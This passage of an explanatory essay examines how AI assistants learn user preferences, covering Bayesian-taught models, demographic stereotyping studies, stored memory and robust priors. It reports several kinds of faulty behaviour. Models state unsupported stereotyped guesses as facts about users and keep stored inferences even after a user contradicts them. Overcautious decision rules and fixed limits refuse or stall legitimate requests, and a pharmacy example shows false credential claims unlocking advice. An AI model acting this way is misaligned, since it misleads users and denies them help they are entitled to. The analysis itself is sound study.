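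A model can carry information without using it, so the researchers also overwrote each model's beliefs about the flyer. They averaged the model's activity over 500 conversations in which the exact assistant was most confident that, say, the flyer liked long flights, then blended this average into the model's activity in other conversations. If a model acts on its beliefs, its recommendation should change in the same cases as the exact assistant's would after the same change of belief. On a scale where a model that never changes its answer scores 50%, the Bayesian-taught model scored 77% and the oracle-trained one 52%.

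Finally, they applied the exact assistant's rule for choosing a flight to the beliefs recovered by the probes. This raised agreement with the exact assistant from 69% to 78% for the oracle-trained model, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-taught model. The Bayesian-taught model's own choices thus already make nearly full use of its beliefs, and its remaining errors come mainly from errors in those beliefs. By contrast, giving the original Gemma correct information about the flyer had hardly improved its recommendations.

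The evidence that these beliefs affect a model's recommendations is weaker for models other than Gemma. Overwriting the beliefs had some effect in Llama 3.1 8B but almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B, although Bayesian teaching had raised Qwen's accuracy from 37% to 68%. Qwen's beliefs may be stored in a form that this method cannot change, or Qwen may produce its recommendations without using them.

### Newer models and demographic profiles

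Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and much more capable models have replaced them, so the 37% figure is weak evidence of how accurate current assistants are. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to larger models and to models trained to reason in words. Related tests of more recent models have examined how much a model's picture of a person depends on the person's group.

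In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, answered 55 questions. In one condition, the model received no information about the person. In another, it received a short profile with details such as age, education, occupation and continent. In a third, it received a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments that mentioned the same details in passing.

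The researchers then checked whether the model's answers or the person's own were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group. GPT-5.1's answers were closer for 81% of people when it had a profile, and for 32% when it had a conversation instead. The human baseline is 50%, which is how often a randomly chosen member of the group is closer than the person.

With a conversation to draw on, GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person's own answers. The average correlation between the model's answers and the person's was 0.58 with no information, 0.61 with a profile, and 0.54 or 0.57 with a conversation, depending on the topic.

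This is unsurprising because GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation from the same demographic profile, so the conversation could reveal little else about what that person believed. Zhong and colleagues also tried 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, and GPT-5.1's answers were again farther from the group's centre than when it was given a profile. The effect therefore also occurs with real conversations, but the test measured only the distance from the centre, not whether the answers matched the person.

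The 81% is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Someone who knew only a person's group and wanted the smallest expected error would, by ordinary shrinkage, give an answer near the group's centre for everyone and score close to 100%. A model that had learned part of what makes a person unusual would also score high. If it gave the person's own answers to ten questions and the group's typical answers to the other 45, it would still normally be closer to the group's centre than the person is.

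In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues added statements about the person's actual values, such as a strong attachment to family, to the profile they gave GPT-5.1. The share of people for whom the model was closer to the centre rose from 81% to 93%. They suggest that the statements reinforced the demographic stereotype. That is possible, but a model could also produce the same rise by using the statements correctly and relying on the person's demographic group for everything else.

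Other results in the paper are harder to defend as sensible caution. A profile lowered the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and people's own from 0.60 to 0.55, yet the model's answers were closer to the group's centre for 69% of people. In the two model families the researchers tested at different sizes, the larger model was closer to the centre more often. So greater capability does not seem to weaken the influence of a demographic label, though two families are a small sample.

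The effect of conversation length varied by model. The table shows how often each model was closer to the centre than the person was, for 200 people in conversations about careers.

| Model | Profile only | One turn | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 85% | 81% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 62% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% | 77% | 74% | 73% |

It is unclear why GPT-5.1 changed suddenly after the third turn. Demographic details were most common in the first turn, so an increase in them cannot explain the change. Whatever the cause, someone who asks a single question is likely to get the stereotyped treatment.

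### People who defy the stereotype

Profiles are most misleading for people whose traits do not fit together in the expected way, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) called these people incongruous personas and found that models were harder to steer toward them. The test prompts stated the unusual opinion, so the model did not have to infer it. When asked to write in that person's voice, the model still sometimes wrote the opinion that the demographic label suggested.

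The gap was widest in politics. On average, 92.5% of the models' statements expressed the requested opinion when it matched the persona's politics, compared with 75.9% when it did not. GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the test, scored 100% and 83.5%, but it showed almost no gap on opinions about race and gender. Many Americans hold such combinations of views. In the survey behind the test, 44.5% of those who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

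*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 150 invented people. Each model received three facts about a person and then did six tasks, such as suggesting a birthday gift or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the three facts supported each claim about the person in the answers. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 95% of 400 sampled claims.

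Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims had no adequate support. The share was higher for tasks that required the model to imagine more, ranging from 27% for gifts to 58% for descriptions of homes. Models therefore relied most on assumptions where they had the least evidence, as a Bayesian learner would, but they presented those assumptions as facts about the user.

A third of the invented people fitted common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another third defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. Unsupported claims were less common for the people who defied stereotypes, at 37.0% compared with 44.8%, and this was true in all 12 models. One plausible reason is that a detail such as a teacher having just lifted 500 pounds gives a model something specific to write about, so it relies less on what teachers are usually like.

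This is encouraging, but the models may not have served those people better. The measure counts unsupported guesses whether they are true or false, and a stereotype is more often true of someone who fits it. Claims based on stereotypes made up 12.7% of all claims for people who fitted the stereotypes and 7.6% for people who did not. If 80% of these claims were true for the first group and 20% for the second, false stereotyped claims would make up 2.5% of all claims for the first group and 6.1% for the second, more than twice the share.

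When asked, the models could often tell what the evidence supported. Sun and colleagues had them list what they could infer from the three facts, and the judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims. As with Gemma and the flights, the models were better at answering direct questions about the user than at using those answers.

### Guesses that the assistant saves

An unsupported guess does more harm if the assistant stores it. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the same 12 models keep a written memory of two users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 18 inferred traits to 125, and the model dropped only 0.4% of its entries per round. In one case, it noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept the note even after the user mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

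The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user had contradicted it, but the evidence is weak because there were only two users. The instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the set-up caused some of the growth. But the instructions did allow models to remove contradicted entries, and developers may well give a real assistant similar instructions.

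For an unusual user, a stored guess can cancel real evidence. Take the 90–10 case, with odds of 99 to 1 against the user liking long flights. The user books one long flight per conversation, which multiplies the odds in favour by 9. The assistant still thinks the user probably prefers short flights, so it writes "prefers short flights" in its memory. If it later treats that note as a new statement from the user, and assumes such statements are right nine times in ten, it divides the odds in favour by 9 and returns to 99 to 1 against. The same thing happens in every later conversation.

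Sun and colleagues recommend that assistants label each stored item as either stated by the user or inferred by the model. If the assistant in the example recorded the bookings and ignored its own guesses when it updated, it would recognise the user's preference after three long flights.

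## Robust priors and what they cost

An assistant that keeps careful records may still start from a prior that fits its user badly. Statisticians face the same problem when they combine old data with new, especially in medicine, and have developed several ways to use prior knowledge while limiting the damage when it is wrong.

### Adding a wider component

A mixture prior addresses slow learning about users far from the average. The designer keeps the usual prior but holds back a small share of the probability, ε, for a much broader one:

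prior = (1 − ε) × usual prior + ε × broad prior

Statisticians call mixing a second distribution into the usual prior ε-contamination. Suppose the usual prior for some preference is a bell curve with centre 0 and variance 1. The designer gives it 90% of the weight and gives the other 10% to a bell curve with the same centre and variance 25. The assistant then observes the user once, with a noise variance of 1.

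It first updates each component as if that component were the whole prior. For an observation of 6, the narrow component gives an estimate of 3 and the wide one 5.77. Then it reweights the components by how well each predicted the observation x:

new weight of the narrow component = 0.9 × f(x) / [0.9 × f(x) + 0.1 × g(x)]

The curves f and g are bell curves with variances 2 and 26, because the noise adds to each component's spread. For an observation of 6, g is about 1,100 times as high as f, so the narrow component's weight drops from 90% to 0.8%. The combined estimate is 5.75. For an observation of 1, the narrow component's weight rises to 96%, and the estimate is 0.52, compared with 0.50 under the narrow prior alone.

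The table gives the expected squared error after one observation.

| User's true value | Observation alone | Narrow prior | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.25 | 2.39 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 9.25 | 1.38 |

If the narrow prior describes the population exactly, the mixture raises the average error only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52. If one user in ten comes from the wide curve, it lowers the average error from 1.10 to 0.60. The mixture has the lower average error once more than about one user in 240 comes from the wide curve. A broad component also satisfies Schwartz's condition for values that the usual prior excluded, provided the assistant can represent them.

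The protection is weakest for moderately unusual users. An observation of 3 is not surprising enough to shift most of the weight away from the narrow component, which keeps 80% of it and pulls the estimate down to 1.77.

Medical statisticians know this pattern because they often supplement a small trial with data from earlier patients. *Robust meta‐analytic‐predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (2014) proposed adding a weakly informative component to the prior so that the analysis reacts faster when old and new patients differ. In draft guidance from January 2026, the FDA, the US drug regulator, explains that some discounting is necessary because adult results used directly as the prior for a trial in children would often overwhelm the children's data, regardless of the children's results. The FDA suggests reading each weight in a mixture as the probability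 that the borrowed data apply. A company that fits its prior to business travellers and then serves families must similarly judge how likely the travellers' data are to apply to families.

Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, simulated trials with 20 new patients and data from 15 earlier patients. They found that borrowing did the most harm when the old and new data differed moderately, because the old data conflicted with the new but still carried weight. In trials with a control group, if the designers could be sure that old and new controls differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations, borrowing raised the chance of detecting a real effect by up to 9.8 percentage points over a test with the same false-positive rate. If the difference could be as large as 0.5 standard deviations, the gain shrank to 0.8 points and the false-positive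 rate could reach 5.2%, about twice the intended 2.5%. They stress that no method of borrowing improves results in every situation.

A mixture can also leave the assistant with two incompatible estimates of the user's values. Suppose the narrow component has a variance of 0.25 and the observation is 3.1. The two components then have nearly equal weight, and the posterior has one peak near 0.6 and another near 3. Its mean is 1.8, close to the lowest point between the peaks, so an assistant that acts on the mean is using a value it considers less likely than either peak. When an assistant finds two strong peaks, which Weru and colleagues interpret as a conflict that the analysis has not resolved, it is a good time to ask the user.

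Making the wide component as wide as possible backfires. With a variance of 100 million instead of 25, its probability is spread so thinly that it predicts an observation of 6 hardly better than the narrow component does. The narrow component therefore keeps 89% of the weight after the observation, and the estimate falls back to 3.3. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows that designers can avoid it by choosing the prior weight and the variance together. In this example, the very wide component would need about 99.5% of the prior weight to behave as the original one did.

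That solution suits a trial, which analyses its data after collecting them. An assistant has to act before it has any data about the user. If it used the same solution, it would start with a 99.5% probability that nothing it had learned about other people applied to that user, so it would have a reason to ask every user questions.

### Noticing that the prior has failed

The mixture adjusts itself without alerting anyone. A test for prior-data conflict instead produces a warning, which an assistant can use to change what it does next. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, work out which results the prior leads one to expect, then calculate the probability of a result at least as improbable as the one observed. For a bell-curve prior with mean M and variance A, and a user's average x with noise variance v, that probability is

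p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|x − M| / √(A + v))]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With the narrow prior above, an observation of 1 gives p = 0.48, and an observation of 6 gives p = 0.00002.

Evans and Moshonov also give a coin-toss example that can be applied to flights. Suppose an assistant expects a user to pick the long flight 20% of the time, and holds that expectation as firmly as if it were based on 25 earlier choices. The user then picks the long flight nine times out of ten. Under the prior, the total probability of results at least this improbable is about one in 8,500. Yet the updated estimate is only (5 + 9)/(25 + 10) = 40%, so an assistant that relied only on this estimate would keep recommending short flights.

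The test can give this warning long before the estimate is accurate. For the earlier user at 4, whose estimate needed 112 observations to come within 0.5 of the true value, the test's p-value falls below the conventional threshold of 0.05 after about six observations. By then the assistant still knows little about what the user wants, but it has good reason to think that its assumptions about people in general do not fit this user.

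The assistant could respond by asking a direct question or by weakening its prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends replacing a prior that fails the test with a less informative one. In the flight example, keeping the prior's centre but reducing its weight from 25 choices to five moves the estimate from 40% to 67%. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) advises against starting with a very diffuse prior to prevent any conflict, because doing so biases the analysis. For an assistant, it would also lose the help that a prior gives with typical users.

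Even when the prior is exactly right, this test with a threshold of 0.05 flags one user in twenty, and more if the assistant repeats it after every choice. A false alarm does little harm if the assistant responds with a short question, but more if it abandons a good prior. The test also misses mildly unusual users. For someone at 1.5, p settles near 0.13 however many observations the assistant makes. The assistant also can't tell from a low p whether the user has unusual values, chose carelessly or lent the account to a relative.

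Evans and Moshonov insist that the analyst test whether any hypothesis in the model fits the data before testing the prior, because testing the prior makes no sense if none does. This check would have caught the error in the assistant whose designer allowed only weights from −1 to 0 on duration, since none of those weights fitted the user's choices. More data can overcome a badly weighted prior, but if the model is faulty, the designer has to repair it.

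### Deciding under several priors

A designer who cannot defend any single prior can work with a set of them. In the 1980s, the statistician James Berger argued for running the analysis with every prior that seems reasonable and seeing how much the conclusions vary.

Suppose the designer keeps the narrow prior with 10% contamination but lets the contamination take any shape, instead of fixing it as a bell curve with variance 25. After an observation of 1, the estimates from all these priors lie between 0.44 and 0.67. After an observation of 6, they lie between 2.6 and 8.6. The mixture's estimate of 5.75 therefore depends heavily on the designer's choice of wide component, though one cannot tell this from the estimate alone. Evans and Englert point out that one can expect a conclusion to be robust to the prior only when the prior and the data do not conflict.

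Suppose there are two kinds of user, and the assistant considers a range of prior probabilities, from 1% to 30%, that a user likes long flights. At first, every prior in the range favours a short flight, so the assistant books one. In the 90–10 case, one long pick changes the range to 8%–79%, so some priors now favour a long flight and others still favour a short one. After three long picks the range is 88%–99.7%, and all of them favour a long flight. An assistant using only the 1% prior would have recommended short flights until the third long pick with no sign of doubt, whereas the assistant using the full range has a reason to ask the user after the first.

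The assistant still needs a rule for acting while its priors differ. Under the minimax rule, it takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the priors in the set. Suppose again that a wrong booking loses 1 and a question loses 0.05. Booking a short flight for a new user has a worst-case expected loss of 0.30, so the assistant asks first.

Asking one question is reasonable, but the rule requires a question about every preference whose upper bound exceeds 5%. An assistant with fifteen such preferences would ask fifteen questions before its first booking, for a total loss of 0.75. If the true probability that each preference is unusual is 1%, and each wrong guess loses 1, booking without asking would lose 0.15 on average.

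Wider sets of priors make the assistant still more cautious. If the designer allows every probability between 0 and 1 in order to exclude nobody, no amount of evidence narrows the range, because for any record of choices some prior in the set was extreme enough to outweigh it. If the assistant cannot ask, and booking nothing loses 0.5, an assistant following the minimax rule books nothing, even for a user who has chosen short flights a thousand times. To avoid this, the designer has to set bounds, which requires much the same judgement about unusual users as choosing a single prior.

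A related rule, minimax regret, compares each action with the best one available for each possible set of values, so it ignores unavoidable losses. In the booking example it gives the same result, because there is a right booking for each possible set of values. It may be more useful for choosing questions than flights. Arcanjo and colleagues list it among the established criteria for deciding which comparison to show a user next.

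### Faults that no prior on values can repair

All of these remedies redistribute probability among values the assistant can already represent. If the assistant has no feature for the stopover city, none of them helps a traveller who chooses flights through Lisbon because her sister lives there.

A more open-minded prior can make the assistant's conclusion worse. Suppose the assistant reads her bookings as an observation of 6 for how much she likes changing planes, when the true value is 0. The narrow prior gives a bad estimate of 3, but the mixture gives a worse one of 5.75. Because her choices fit "likes changing planes" well, the first of Evans and Moshonov's checks also detects no problem until she refuses a connection in Frankfurt that the assistant offers her.

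A wrong choice model has the same effect. If a user always takes the first flight on the list, and the longest flight is listed first, a broad prior lets the assistant wrongly infer sooner that the user prefers long flights. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the softmax formula treats mistakes as random, although people make systematic ones, such as giving too much weight to small probabilities. Designers could add known biases to the choice model, but they may leave out important ones.

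These faults need different fixes, such as letting users explain a choice in their own words or showing the same flights in a different order. Reordering the flights would quickly reveal a user who always picks the first one listed.

### Tests on people's preferences

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether mixture priors of this kind, conflict tests or sets of priors help an assistant learn the values of unusual users. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from theory, clinical trials and regional statistics.

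In the closest experiment, Arcanjo and colleagues had an assistant give every preference the same broad spread around a language model's guess. This guarded against overconfidence but slowed learning. When they kept the guesses but took the spreads and correlations from other people's choices, the assistant learned faster on every dataset except the Swiss survey. A designer who gives every preference the same broad spread thus loses useful knowledge about which preferences vary most and which go together. Arcanjo and colleagues leave to future work an assistant that revises its prior when a user's choices contradict it.

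Other researchers have used mixtures to represent several known kinds of people. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward model with several, one for each subpopulation, and weights them according to the prompt. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) represents a group of decision makers as a mixture of types. In its tests, results stayed competitive when everyone was of the same type and changed little when the method assumed the wrong number of types. This is encouraging about errors in the mixture itself, but the tests measured the quality of the final solutions and don't settle how well the method handles a person who fits none of the types. A broad component is meant to cover that person, and none of the types in either method serves that purpose.

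### The case for keeping a strong prior

If a prior is correct, no other way of using the same data has a lower average error. The mixture added only 4% to the error in the first example, but a designer with good data has no reason to accept even that. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests, priors fitted to hundreds of other people kept outperforming the alternatives as choices accumulated, although the new users came from the same surveys as those people.

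Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, found a similar advantage for ordinary pooling in data on lip cancer in Scottish districts. They compared pooling, which pulls each district's estimate toward those of its neighbours, with the horseshoe, a heavy-tailed prior under which each district probably needs either almost complete pooling or hardly any. Pooling with neighbours best predicted the districts left out of the analysis, but the horseshoe was better at identifying districts with exceptionally high or low rates. An assistant could use a strong pooling prior to make recommendations and a robust one like the horseshoe to decide which users to question.

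Heavy tails also lead an assistant to give too much weight to flukes, such as Johnstone's lucky start in baseball, and to faulty records. *Shrinkage with Robustness* (Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa, 2020) introduces priors with even heavier tails than the Cauchy distribution. These priors hardly shrink large values, which helps only if those values are genuine.

Suppose 1% of users belong to the wide curve, 2% of records are faulty (because a relative used the account, for example), and the noise in a faulty record has a variance of 100. After an observation of 6, an assistant that ignores faults estimates 5.5. One that allows for them calculates that a typical user with a faulty record is 1.7 times as probable as an unusual user with a good one, and it estimates 2.2. Whether to believe surprising evidence therefore depends on whether unusual users or faulty records are rarer. A second observation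 near 6 would show that the user is unusual, since two independent faults seldom agree, so the cautious assistant loses little by waiting for one.

Some users mislead an assistant deliberately. A pharmacy's assistant might, for example, give certain dosage advice only if it is at least 90% sure that the user is a nurse. Suppose that 1% of its users are nurses, who all say so, and that 2% of the others falsely claim to be nurses. A claim to be a nurse then raises the probability from 1% to 34%, and the assistant declines to give the advice. If a designer raised the prior to 20% to be fair to rare users, the same claim would raise the probability to 93%. The assistant would then advise everyone who made the claim, and about two thirds of them would be lying.

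Designers may also want to make it harder for users to get help with harmful aims. If an assistant does whatever it believes the user wants, a very low prior on the user wanting to hurt someone provides some protection, because the assistant will favour innocent explanations and act on those.

### Keeping beliefs apart from limits on action

One reply is that this protection belongs in the rules for how the assistant acts. The assistant would estimate the user's values as accurately as it can, and separate limits would determine which of the user's wishes it carries out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role and agreed among the people it affects, instead of simply satisfying its user's preferences. Such standards could provide these limits.

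For a single decision, a sceptical prior and a stricter threshold for acting can have the same effect. An assistant that starts at odds of 99 to 1 against a hypothesis and acts on it once the odds are even needs evidence that favours it by a factor of 99, and so does an assistant that starts at even odds and waits until they reach 99 to 1 in favour. In some trials, the FDA allows a sceptical prior to take the place of a stricter decision rule.

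The equivalence fails when the assistant uses the same belief for several purposes, as it normally does. A low prior on the user liking long flights also affects which flights the assistant lists, which questions it asks and how it interprets the user's next choice. A stricter rule for one action does not affect those other uses.

A low prior is also a poor safeguard against harmful aims, because evidence can overcome it. In the 90–10 case, seven consistent choices outweigh even a prior of one in a million, so someone who wanted help with something harmful would only have to persist. Worse, the low prior makes the assistant slower to recognise that a user means harm and that it should stop helping. Fixed limits on what the assistant will help with do not weaken with repetition, and an assistant that has them benefits as much from accurate beliefs about bad intentions as about good ones.

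The reply is weaker where a limit depends on a belief about the user. The pharmacy assistant has to judge whether the user is a nurse before it can apply its rule, so a distorted prior changes what it does even though the rule stays the same. There the designer should keep a prior that matches the real frequency of nurses among users, or require evidence that is harder to fake, such as a staff login. The flight assistant needs no such protection, because a traveller who falsely claims to like long flights harms nobody else. A designer can therefore give unusual tastes a higher prior than their real frequency, while staying strict about claims that unlock something dangerous.

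Limits on an assistant's actions can also reflect assumptions about typical people. A rule against booking any journey over 30 hours, written to catch errors, also blocks a traveller who enjoys crossing a continent slowly. The assistant may refuse her request even if it fully understands what she wants. She can at least see the rule and contest it, which she could not do if the obstacle were a low probability the assistant assigned to her preference.

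Separating beliefs from actions is hardest in a language model, where the same learned parameters produce both. Dierking and colleagues meant to change only their models' default answers, but the training also made the models worse at recognising the opposite view. Training a model to refuse certain requests might likewise impair its understanding of the people who make them. A developer can check for this by testing whether the model still recognises and accurately describes the values it has learned not to act on.
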